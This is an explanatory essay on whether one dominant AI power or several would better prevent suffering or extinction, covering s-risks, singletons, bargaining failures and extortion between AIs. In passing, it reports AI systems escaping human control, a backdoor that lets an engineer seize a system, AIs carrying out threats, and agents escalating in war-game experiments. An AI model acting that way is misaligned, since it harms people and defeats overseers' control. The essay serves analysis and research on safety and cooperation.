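# One Dominant AI Power or Several: How Priorities About Suffering and Survival Change the Answer

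## What the two priorities and the two outcomes mean

Artificial intelligence may come to exceed human ability at nearly every task, and whoever controls the strongest systems could then hold more power than any state ever has. Writers on AI safety and governance distinguish two broad outcomes. In a unipolar outcome, one actor (a person, an institution or an AI) can settle every major question, and no rival can stop it. In a multipolar outcome, two or more actors each hold enough power that none can impose its will on the rest. Which outcome is preferable depends partly on forecasts and partly on what a person most wants to avoid. People with a suffering-focused priority put preventing extreme suffering ahead of other aims for the long-term future, while those with a survival-focused priority put preventing human extinction first.

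People can disagree about which outcome is better even when they agree on every probability. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both think that if one AI power wins, there is a 20% chance of human extinction and a 1% chance of a future full of terrible suffering. If several powers share the world, they put the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of the terrible future at 3%. Otherwise, they expect things to go well. These figures are illustrative. Ruth prefers one power because she cares most about preventing suffering, while Daniel prefers several because he cares most about survival.

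If extinction has a value of 0, a good future G, and the terrible future −S, then one power is worth 0.79G − 0.01S and several powers are worth 0.87G − 0.03S. One power is therefore better exactly when S is more than four times G. If Ruth thinks S is a hundred times G and Daniel thinks the two are equal, she will favor one power and he will favor several, even if they agree on every probability in the forecast.

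The choice also depends on the forecast. War and extortion need at least two sides, so Ruth might expect fewer horrors under one power. With several powers, one bad controller need not be fatal to everyone, so Daniel might expect better odds of survival. But many people with Ruth's values fear a single cruel ruler more than rival powers, and many with Daniel's values fear an arms race. If the 1% and the 3% above were swapped, Ruth and Daniel would both choose several powers.

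### Suffering on an astronomical scale

The standard term for what Ruth fears is a suffering risk, or s-risk. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) define it as a risk whose bad outcome would bring about "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", meaning an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Space settlement and computing could make suffering on that scale possible. They cite estimates that one star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of that population were miserable, their suffering would exceed that caused by all the atrocities in history.

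Suffering outcomes fall into three classes, which can overlap. In an astronomical suffering outcome, only part of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that this part's suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's past. In a net suffering outcome, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness at some point. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the imbalance holds across everyone who will ever live. The classes matter because moral theories differ on which outcomes are acceptable. A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, might tolerate a period of net suffering if it led to much more happiness later, but would always reject the pan-generational kind.

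DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses a relative measure of suffering. It keeps an older wording, "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering, where "significant" means large compared with the suffering people should expect in the future anyway. A vast and mostly happy civilization with a wretched minority might not count as an s-risk on this measure, though it almost automatically would on Sotala and Gloor's absolute measure.

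Moral views differ on how much an s-risk should count against the good things in the same future. Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* classifies moral views by what they recommend in practice. Downside-focused views mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely, while upside-focused views mainly recommend bringing about very good ones, typically a huge flourishing civilization that lasts. One of Gloor's examples shows why people with downside-focused views concentrate on the worst cases. In it, life continues on Earth much as it is now in 10% of futures, and misery spreads through space in another 10%. Turning all the Earthbound futures into paradises would prevent less suffering than cutting the chance of the spacefaring disaster by one percentage point.

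Whether a view is downside-focused depends partly on empirical beliefs. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally could still focus on disasters if preventing them proved easier than creating paradises. Gloor guesses that a near-ideal spacefaring civilization is about forty times less likely than the broad range of spacefaring futures with far less happiness. A more optimistic person with the same values could be upside-focused.

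Downside-focused views also vary in strength. A near-paradise in which 1% of lives are constant misery is close to the best possible future on upside-focused views, roughly level with the world as it is on weakly downside-focused views, and well on the way to catastrophe on strongly downside-focused views. On the most extreme views, which DiGiovanni lists among several suffering-focused positions, no quantity of good things can justify a net increase in the most intense suffering. For someone with such a view, S in Ruth's calculation is larger than any multiple of G, so one power is better on Ruth's forecast however many happy lives are lost.

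### Two reasons to care about survival

Daniel could hold his priority because he wants people alive today to keep living, or because he wants humanity to have an enormous and good future. Both reasons support the same slogans, but they can lead to opposite policies.

The argument from future lives comes mainly from the philosophers Derek Parfit and Nick Bostrom. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because only extinction rules out all later human history. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) calculated that a billion people living sustainably on Earth for another billion years would add up to at least 10^16 lives. Lowering the risk of losing that future by one millionth of one percentage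 point is then worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. Anyone who accepts this arithmetic should be willing to wait a long time for safer AI.

A person who counts only those already alive gets a very different answer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and about 1,400 years with it if AI-driven medicine held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%. The model deliberately leaves out future generations, and in more elaborate versions some delay is often best. Still, it is odd that a concern for keeping people alive can justify such a large risk of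 human extinction.

Humanity could also survive and still have a bad future. *Existential risk*, a term Bostrom made standard, covers the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that a world tyranny might last forever with everybody alive, and that an AI might ruin the future while conserving humans much as humans conserve giant pandas. It also gives a hypothetical example that bears directly on the choice between one power and several. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian grip would make all later civilization 5% less valuable. If extinction is worth nothing, refusing the government keeps 99% of the future's value in expectation and accepting it keeps 95%. Someone who wants the best future would therefore refuse the government,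 even though someone whose sole aim is to avoid extinction would accept it.

Most people hold both priorities. They would give up a good deal to avoid either extinction or a hellish future, but they differ in how much weight they give each, which is the ratio of S to G. Doubt about ethics is another reason to hold both. DiGiovanni notes that a person unsure which moral theory is correct may do best to choose actions that many theories approve of. This strengthens the case for reducing s-risks, since nearly every theory condemns severe suffering, but others use the same consideration to argue for avoiding extinction, so that humans survive to think the question through.

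### Four things "unipolar" can mean

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a world under one power a singleton, meaning a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it must have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

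The concept is broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed out of sight. Even a moral code could qualify if its followers had to favour one another and it spread until people no longer gained by holding out. That singleton would have no actor in charge, so it would be a marginal case of a unipolar outcome. A singleton may contain any number of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Their characteristic danger is that if the singleton turns bad, so does all of civilization.

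To judge whether an arrangement amounts to one power, it is useful to ask whether its parts can fight each other and whether a single failure would take everything down. Ordinary uses of "unipolar" blur these two tests by conflating at least four separate matters.

Some writers decide whether a future is unipolar by counting AI systems, while others count whoever controls them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, call a future unipolar when a single superintelligence shapes it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* applies the word both to a government that nationalizes the AI laboratories and to an AI that breaks out of human control, although humans are in charge only in the first case. The two counts can differ widely, since one dictator might run thousands of unrelated AIs, or ten governments might share one. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) includes both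 humans and AIs in its model, in which several humans hand tasks to AI agents that then deal with each other on the humans' behalf. Trouble can arise in such a setting because an AI departs from its owner's wishes, or because the AIs obey perfectly and their owners are enemies.

The number of powers during development is also a poor guide to the number at the end. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AIs, a leader and a follower, each trying to secure itself. The leader ends up alone if it can prepare an attack in less time than the follower's lag plus the time the follower needs to prepare a defence. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single survivor is nearly certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the probability falls to about 0.3%. These inputs are only illustrations, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein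 think long lags and fast attacks are fairly likely. The survivor also need not be one of the original contestants. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a state with a decisive lead could replace the anarchy of international relations with a hierarchy, but that an AI that escaped control might end up at the top.

A unified world could come about by conquest or by agreement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes conquest, in which an actor gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to take lasting control of the world) and uses it to stop every other AI program by force. Bostrom also allows for agreement, with support building slowly or following a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations followed the world wars. Trying to impose a singleton on opponents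 who still have significant power could be disastrous, while a singleton set up before anyone holds a decisive lead could divide the benefits more fairly. A person may therefore favour a unified world but oppose every present attempt to create one by conquest.

Finally, a power that rules Earth may not control space. A world government would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense if there were independent space colonies within its reach. DiGiovanni warns that if space settlement begins before humanity has reflected properly on its values, the distances between civilizations could severely hinder any joint effort against s-risks. The astronomical numbers behind s-risks come mostly from space, so a united Earth that let its settlers scatter would give Ruth little of what she wanted from unity.

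### Four hard cases

*A million copies of one AI.* Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that software copies of a human brain could act as a single body if someone regularly replaced each one with a fresh copy of the same saved state before its values drifted. A government could staff an army and a police force this way. Copies that drift are harder to count. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix an internet connection, and ask whether one agent or eighteen did the work. They distinguish thin identity, which ties an AI's actions to a responsible human, from thick identity, which identifies an AI agent by its stable and coherent goals. By the thick standard, copies are one agent as long as their goals match.

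Experiments on current models suggest that copies of one model do not automatically count as one power. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) placed models in a simulated economy where each instance pays for its upkeep in credits and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. Each model could choose to let itself shut down so that another instance would gain 10,000 credits. GPT Sol 5.6 accepted at a high rate when the prompt called the other instance its "continuation" and almost never when the prompt called it a "fork", although the two descriptions were otherwise the same. Claude Fable 5.1 cooperated with nearly everyone, whether or not they were copies. Perrault and Wilder caution that changes of framing can dramatically alter such behaviour, so the results may not carry over to other settings. A million copies with stable, matching goals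 are one power on both tests, because they have nothing to fight over and they all share the same flaws. Without matching goals, they are many similar AIs rather than one power.

Shulman sketches how states that distrust each other might enforce a treaty. Each contributes copies of its own trusted minds to joint inspection teams, every member can alert the world to a violation, and regular resets prevent the inspectors from taking secrets home. Shulman argues that this arrangement, extended far enough, could become a global singleton. Two states under such a treaty could reasonably be called multipolar while either can withdraw and rearm, and unipolar once the joint body can overrule both on every major question. A treaty that covers only AI falls in between. It may remove one cause of war while leaving two governments, each able to survive the other's collapse into tyranny. Both Ruth and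 Daniel could like that combination.

If one government can direct three rival AI companies and no foreign state can resist it, the outcome is unipolar, however fiercely the companies compete, because they share one controller. If other states can resist, the world is multipolar, even though one government controls all of this country's AI. Both conclusions assume that the government's control is real. Arbel and colleagues stress that AI agents make decisions their human principals never review and may pursue goals those principals never intended. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* raises the possibility that an engineer could take command of a system through a hidden backdoor. The number of powers could then rise without anyone in office noticing.

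*One AI that later meets an alien civilization.* On Bostrom's definition, two singletons can exist in the same universe if they are too far apart to affect each other. An AI that rules everything humans have ever reached is therefore a singleton until another civilization comes within its reach, when it becomes one of at least two powers. Any peace it brought held only within its own domain, and the danger of war and extortion returns with far larger forces on each side. Gloor remarks that the observable universe appears to be empty, so the meeting may never happen. Colonies that left Earth early and became independent would pose the same problem.

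## The argument that several powers would cause more suffering than one

Ruth might defend her preference for one power like this:

1. Several AI powers will have goals that clash.
2. Some of those clashes will end in war, or in threats that one side carries out.
3. Conflict of that kind could cause suffering on a vast scale.
4. One power has no rival to fight.
5. So a person who puts preventing suffering first should prefer one power.

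The argument can hold even if war is unlikely, because it compares two kinds of future. A 2% chance of a conflict that torments vast numbers of minds would give Ruth enough reason to avoid having several powers, unless a single power would cause as much suffering in other ways. Most of the dispute is about why intelligent rivals would fight when they could bargain, and why their fighting would cause suffering as well as destruction.

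### Clashing goals

Separate powers will almost certainly want incompatible things at some point. Obedient AI would not prevent this, because an AI that faithfully serves its owner also takes its owner's side in every quarrel. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that in nearly all real dealings between agents, each party can gain by agreeing and can also gain at the other's expense. If AI systems do what their users want, their dealings should have the same mix of shared and conflicting interests as dealings between people.

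Growing wealth might make many conflicts less intense. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, discusses the idea that richer people care less about each extra dollar they could take from a neighbor, so they have less reason to fight for it. Moral and political disagreements might also shrink if many of them rest on questions of fact. But this satiation is a contingent feature of human psychology, as Assadi notes, and an AI need not share it. Two AIs that each want as much of the universe as possible for their own projects would still have reason to fight, however rich they became.

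### Why rivals that can bargain might still fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided. The political scientist James Fearon built the standard model of why they sometimes fight anyway. Two states dispute a prize worth 1. State A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the two states c_A and c_B. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B, so both prefer peace if A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is the total cost of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives the example of two players who can either split $100 by agreement or pay $20 each for an even chance of winning it all. War is worth $30 to each player, so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 is better for both.

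The result assumes that neither side enjoys risk and that they can divide the prize. Fearon doubts that many prizes are truly indivisible, since states can compensate each other with money or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have to allocate construction contracts.

This is awkward for Ruth's argument, because the more terrible a war between AI powers would be, the wider the range of deals that both would prefer to it. On Fearon's account, essentially two things can still make rational states fight. They may have private information and a reason to lie about it, or they may be unable to make a promise the other side can trust.

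*Private information.* Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost them 20 in total. The first side makes a single offer, which its rival either accepts or rejects by fighting. The first side thinks there is a 70% chance that the rival is the weaker type, for whom war is worth 30, and a 30% chance that it is the stronger type, for whom war is worth 45. War leaves 80 between the two sides, so it is worth 50 to the first side against the weaker rival and 35 against the stronger one.

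| Offer to the rival | Rival's war value is 30 (70% likely) | Rival's war value is 45 (30% likely) | First side's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Peace; first side keeps 70 | War; first side gets 35 | 59.5 |
| 45 | Peace; first side keeps 55 | Peace; first side keeps 55 | 55 |

The first side does better on average with the low offer of 30, so it makes that offer and accepts a 30% chance of war. It would make the safe offer only if it thought the chance of facing the stronger rival was above about 43%.

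The first side would also offer 45 and keep the peace if the two sides' combined losses from war rose above 35 and the whole increase fell on the first side. But only losses that the decision-makers feel can deter them, so the agony of prisoners, bystanders or digital minds affects the decision only if one of the powers cares about it. Two callous powers might therefore expect to lose little from a war that Ruth would consider the worst event in history.

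The first side could ask its rival how strong it is, but a weak rival would gain 15 by claiming to be strong. Fearon shows that, for this reason, announcements that require no sacrifice generally leave the risk of war unchanged. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but a bluffing Russia would have given the same one, and the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Signals that require sacrifice, such as mobilizing troops, are easier to believe, but the ones that best distinguish a determined state from a bluffing one often create a real risk of war.

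AI might make honesty easier to prove. Unlike a human leader, whose mind cannot be inspected, an AI might be able to show its code, or use cryptography to prove one fact (say, that it could retaliate after an attack) while hiding the rest. Assadi thinks it is premature to count on this. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings about as poorly as humans understand their own brains. People may also miss deliberate flaws in short programs they can read. A 2015 contest asked programmers to write software for nuclear inspections that would look sound to expert judges but secretly give false results. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, which would have let a state claim credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

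Rivals with no secrets from each other could still fight if nobody can enforce their promises. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the first has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could give it 60% of the disputed resources to match those odds, but those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would then stop it from demanding more.

The danger of war is greatest when power is shifting. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power underlie several kinds of bargaining breakdown. Suppose the leading AI power has an 80% chance of winning a war today, but only a 40% chance next year because its rival is catching up. The prize is worth 100, and fighting costs each side 10. War now is worth 70 to the leader. Next year the rival could get 50 by fighting, so the leader could keep at most 50 in a settlement. The rival would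 promise the leader 70 today to avoid war, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise. Unless the rival can hand over something now that it could never take back, the leader does better by attacking. If AI capabilities grow quickly, shifts like this might take only months.

Assadi considers two ways states could reduce the problem. They could place money in escrow and forfeit it if they broke the agreement, or they might build robots together to enforce a treaty. The robots would help only if each state could be sure that the other had not tampered with them.

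### Racing to commit first

A technology that let AIs make binding promises would also let them make binding threats. Hammond and colleagues call such commitments "dual-use". Ransomware, for example, works better if the criminal can guarantee to restore the victim's files after payment.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how this could lead to disaster. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. Each therefore has a reason to throw the wheel away first, and if both do so at once, both die. AIs that decide purely by expected consequences could face the same temptation in any serious dispute. The first to commit gets most of what it wants, so each is under pressure to commit before learning much about the other.

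The commitments need not be aggressive. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying by different rules of fair division. One uses the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. If they must divide 100 units and the first AI has no use for more than 50, the Nash solution gives each side 50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI about 33 and the second about 67. Each AI would see the other's demand as bullying and would be committed to punishing it.

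One objection is that a very intelligent AI should see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may act on an AI before it is wise enough to know better. Another objection is that serious threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. But people cannot rewrite their own minds to make a vow unbreakable, and some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human bully. Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem.

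The race to commit first also depends on other agents giving in. If enough of them habitually and firmly resist exploitation, a bully mostly wastes its resources, and its victims may gang up on it. A compulsory delay before commitments became binding might also help, since each side could withdraw after seeing what the other had done. But agents might then race to exploit the rules of the delay.

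Governments have already built automatic commitments into weapons. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders. Human control weakens such a commitment because an enemy may hope that the human will relent. Hammond and colleagues warn that this creates an incentive to hand such decisions to AI. But keeping a person in charge does not guarantee safety. In 2003 an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

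In a 2021 overview of its work, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing s-risks, listed possible causes of conflict between intelligent agents. Besides private information, untrustworthy promises and incompatible commitments, the list includes mistakes about what the other side has done, such as a false alarm about a missile launch, and a lack of interest in agreement or even a wish to do harm. Only this last cause would mean that an AI's goals had gone wrong, so the others could start a war even between AIs that served their owners perfectly.

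### Experiments with AI agents

Separately built AIs can fail to work together even when they have the same goal. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, to drive by different rules. One learned the American practice of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of moving left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

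The Center on Long-Term Risk reports a related result from a study by Stastny and colleagues, who used a learning method called LOLA to train agents in two repeated games. Agents from separate training runs did well together in the prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. But they often reached outcomes that were needlessly bad for both in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Rival developers' AIs would also be trained separately, and most serious disputes, like Bach or Stravinsky, have more than one outcome that someone could call fair.

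Hammond and colleagues also describe three experiments from 2024 in which language models had partly conflicting interests:

- Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in groups that shared a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.
- Rivera and colleagues put AI agents in charge of eight simulated countries. All five models they tested showed some form of escalation, and arms races emerged even from neutral starting conditions.
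- Vallinder and Hughes let agents inherit successful strategies from earlier generations in a repeated cooperation game. Populations of Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini was frequently below 60%.

These models are now well out of date. Escalating also has no real consequences for a simulated country, so the war games are weak evidence about an AI with its own survival at stake. The differences between the models in the last experiment are more informative, because all three started with similar capabilities. This suggests that developers can make AIs much more or less prone to conflict without changing how capable they are.

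### How conflict could cause vast suffering

War matters to Daniel because it could cause extinction, but Ruth needs a link between war and vast suffering. A war between AIs that destroyed many machines but hurt nobody would not be an s-risk, nor would one that killed everyone quickly. In a discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, one commenter argued that an AI with no moral concerns would have little reason to want humans to suffer when it could do without them, but still thought that conflict and carried-out threats were the most plausible way for suffering on that scale to arise.

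Some of the suffering could be a by-product. Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* discusses "sentient subroutines", parts of a larger computer system that can themselves feel. An AI indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of them to do research or manage its robots. Gloor suggests that futures without a singleton may contain especially many, because a power with intelligent rivals must constantly model them and react under time pressure, and these tasks may be relevant to the development of sentience. This would apply to a tense peace as well as a war. The suggestion is a guess, since nobody knows which computations can feel anything.

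Extortion could give an indifferent power a reason to create suffering on purpose. Suppose one AI cares only about making paperclips and another cares about suffering. The paperclip maker might get the compassionate AI to hand over territory by threatening to create a billion tormented minds. The compassionate AI would never create those minds itself, but without it nobody would have a reason to make the threat, because a paperclip maker would give up nothing to prevent suffering. Gloor describes a future in which humans succeed in giving an AI their values, and unaligned rivals then make it stop competing by threatening to do things that are bad by those values. In 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

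Human armies have used the same method. Gloor mentions sieges in which the attackers promised to spare civilians from torture if the defenders surrendered.

A threat causes torment only when the target refuses and the threatener follows through, although a threat that works still transfers resources to a power that cares less about suffering. Following through gains the threatener nothing in that dispute, so it would do so mainly because it had bound itself in advance or wanted others to fear it. Threats can fail for the same reasons that bargaining fails in Fearon's model. The threatener may underestimate how much the target will endure, or the target may mistake a real threat for a bluff. In the worst case, one side has committed never to give in and the other has committed always to punish refusal.

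If Ruth makes one of several powers more humane, she reduces the suffering it would cause through neglect, but she also gives the others a power they can extort. If every power were entirely callous, such threats would move none of them. Kokotajlo remarks that if an AI with good values ended up fighting other value systems, its makers might wish they had built a paperclip maximizer instead.

Spite is another possible cause. Hammond and colleagues note that evolution plausibly favored vengefulness and aggression in humans, and that training could favor the same traits in AIs if it rewarded them for beating one another. An AI that valued revenge for its own sake might carry out a threat even when it had nothing to gain. Developers could reduce this danger by rewarding each AI for its own results, regardless of how its competitors did.

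### Competition without war

Rivals could also cause enormous suffering even at peace. If a practice gives its users an advantage, each power may have to adopt it or fall behind, even when all of them dislike it. Assadi calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

The spread of farming may be an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, and larger populations tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. No one could decide for humanity as a whole whether to make the change.

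Digital minds could evolve much faster, because their owners could copy and modify them at will. In Assadi's example, competition between these minds might favor greater concentration, more joy in work or more fear of underperforming. If fear produced the best workers, a power that refused to use frightened minds would lose ground to one that used them. Competition among space settlers might similarly favor those who used all their resources to reproduce and claim more territory. In their work on s-risks, Sotala and Gloor treat competitive incentives as one source of danger, and Gloor lists Darwinian and economic competition among the historical causes of large-scale suffering.

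It is much less clear that such a future would be full of suffering. The most productive workers might be happy, or they might feel nothing. Assadi also cites Bostrom's suggestion that digital minds could lose consciousness if it did not help them compete. Someone who wants a flourishing civilization would see that as a catastrophe, but there would be no suffering for Ruth to prevent. Writers disagree about how good or bad life in an evolutionary future would be, and Assadi leaves the question open.

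Arrangements other than one power could also stop the process. Assadi identifies three possible ways to stop it: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a defensive advantage so great that each power can safely ignore the others. If at least one of these is necessary, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are absent, leaving aside the possibility that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. For illustration, if the chance of no world government is 60%, the chance of then having no strong coordination is 50%, and the chance of then having no lasting defensive advantage is 50%, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 15%.

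Coordination and defense both leave several powers in place. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing without outside enforcement. They limited the number of licenses, drew lots for fishing spots, and moved along one spot each day so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. Countries have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Two AI powers that agreed never to use workers that suffer would face a harder problem, since cheating might be profitable and easy to hide inside a data center. Assadi still thinks promoting coordination between countries may be more promising than promoting a world government, partly because a world government could become a global tyranny.

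### Making rivals less likely to fight

Even if Ruth accepts that conflict between AI powers is a leading cause of s-risks, she could try to make the rivals better at avoiding conflict instead of trying to bring about a single power. This is the approach of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda that draws on game theory, international relations and machine learning. Its 2019 preface lists questions about how AIs could make credible commitments, how they could bargain peacefully, and how human overseers would behave in a dispute. Another question in the agenda is whether several powers would in fact be more dangerous than one. According to a summary that a commenter posted with the preface, widely distributed power looks worse at first glance, but research on international relations gives a more complicated picture.

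One proposal, "collaborative game specification", addresses disagreements about the facts. AIs would first agree on an explicit model of their dispute, including how likely each side is to be bluffing, and then apply a shared rule to settle it. In the bargaining example above, this could prevent a war caused by the first side misjudging its rival. But the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the method would not help AIs that had already committed to incompatible rules.

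A more unusual proposal is to give an AI a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal meant only to draw threats away from the things that matter. Suppose a compassionate AI is made to care as much about keeping a harmless button unpressed as it does about preventing torment. A rival who wants its territory can now threaten to press the button instead of threatening to create tormented minds. If the AI would give in to either threat 70% of the time, the rival can expect to gain as much territory with the button, and pressing it takes fewer resources than creating the minds. In the other 30% of cases, the AI refuses and the rival presses the button, but nobody suffers.

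Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the idea into a general theory of *safe Pareto improvements*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The theory starts with the strategies the parties would use by default, such as always carrying out threats and never giving in to them. The aim is to find a change to the game that is certain to leave every party at least as well off when they play those strategies. As the Center on Long-Term Risk explains, an AI can see that such a change would help without estimating how likely any future conflict is. But the theory relies on the parties being transparent to each other.

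A surrogate goal leaves the other side no worse off, so the other side has no reason to resist it. Building an AI that never gives in does take something away from the other side, which may respond by making commitments of its own.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies this theoretical idea to agents built on language models. The researchers want an agent to respond to a threat against its surrogate goal as it would to an ordinary threat. They also try to leave its response to ordinary threats unchanged, because an incompetent threatener might not notice the surrogate goal and might make ordinary threats anyway. They stress that the surrogate goal must be credible, because a rival that suspects the agent doesn't care about the button will go back to threatening what the agent does care about.

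Surrogate goals have other limits. They would not stop a sadistic power, which would want the suffering itself. Because a threat against a button is so easy to carry out, rivals might make more threats, and compassionate powers could lose more of their resources. A surrogate goal protects only the AI that has one, so one careless developer could leave its AI exposed.

The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that intelligent AIs will often find ways to cooperate on their own, since cooperation is useful for most goals, but it still sees reasons for starting work on this now. Competition may leave little time for thought once powerful systems exist, and early AIs could lock in bad bargaining habits when they design their successors. AI developers may also need to agree in advance on the standards their systems will use in negotiations, because two excellent but different standards can still conflict.

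How much this work would have to achieve depends on the forecast. In the example from the previous section, Ruth put the chance of a terrible future at 3% with several powers and 1% with one, and considered that future a hundred times as bad as a good future is good. If the chance of extinction under each arrangement stayed the same, she would switch to preferring several powers once better cooperation had cut the 3% to about 1.1%. That is a large reduction to expect from methods that are still at an early stage. But she could pursue it without putting anyone in charge of the world, and Daniel would have good reason to help her.

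### Whether one power would have no one to fight

A single power has no rival by definition for as long as it lasts, since a rebellion that could seriously challenge it would mean the world was no longer unipolar. But that power may not last long enough. Assadi points out that a world government could rule for a million years before splitting into competing states, and that would still be only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will support life.

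One power on Earth may also meet rivals in space, which would bring back the danger of war and extortion and, as Assadi notes, uncontrolled competition. Distance might help. Some writers think that space favors defenders, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Until then, a power that had unified Earth peacefully might be badly prepared to meet rivals, because it would have had no equals to practice bargaining with. Kokotajlo's two AIs, which settle on their rules of fairness separately and meet only many years later, could easily come from different stars. Surrogate goals and safer bargaining methods would therefore be useful to Ruth even if she got the single power she wanted.

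Her conclusion also requires that a power without rivals would not cause as much suffering on its own. If that power were cruel, there would be no rival to stop it.

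## Why a single ruler could cause more suffering than rivals

Tyrants today depend on the cooperation of soldiers, tax officials and engineers, and they all eventually die. A person who ruled the world through AI might need nobody's help and might live indefinitely. Ruth would have escaped the danger of war between AI powers, but everyone who lived afterwards would be subject to one set of values. Some writers who share her priority think the very worst futures could arise this way.

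### Cruel rulers

Psychologists use the name *Dark Tetrad* for four personality traits:

- Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for personal gain, with little regard for morality.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a strong need for admiration.
- Psychopathy combines callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt.
- Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain.

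Most people have these traits to a small degree, and the traits tend to occur together. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found substantial correlations among the first three.

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, call people malevolent if they show clear signs of very high levels of at least some of these traits. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler ordered his men to hang the 1944 plotters against him with piano wire and film their deaths. His minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly.

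Althaus and Baumann suspect that malevolent people reach the top more often than chance would suggest, partly because they want power more than most people do. In a revolution or civil war, they also have an advantage over anyone who hesitates to betray a friend or order a murder. If 2% of the contenders in a power struggle are malevolent, and each is five times as likely to win as an ordinary contender, the chance that a malevolent person wins is about 9%.

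Other people may not recognize the danger in time. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Psychologists have mostly studied psychopaths in prison, who tend to be violent and impulsive. The most dangerous psychopaths combine callousness with self-control, and they have good reason to seem kind.

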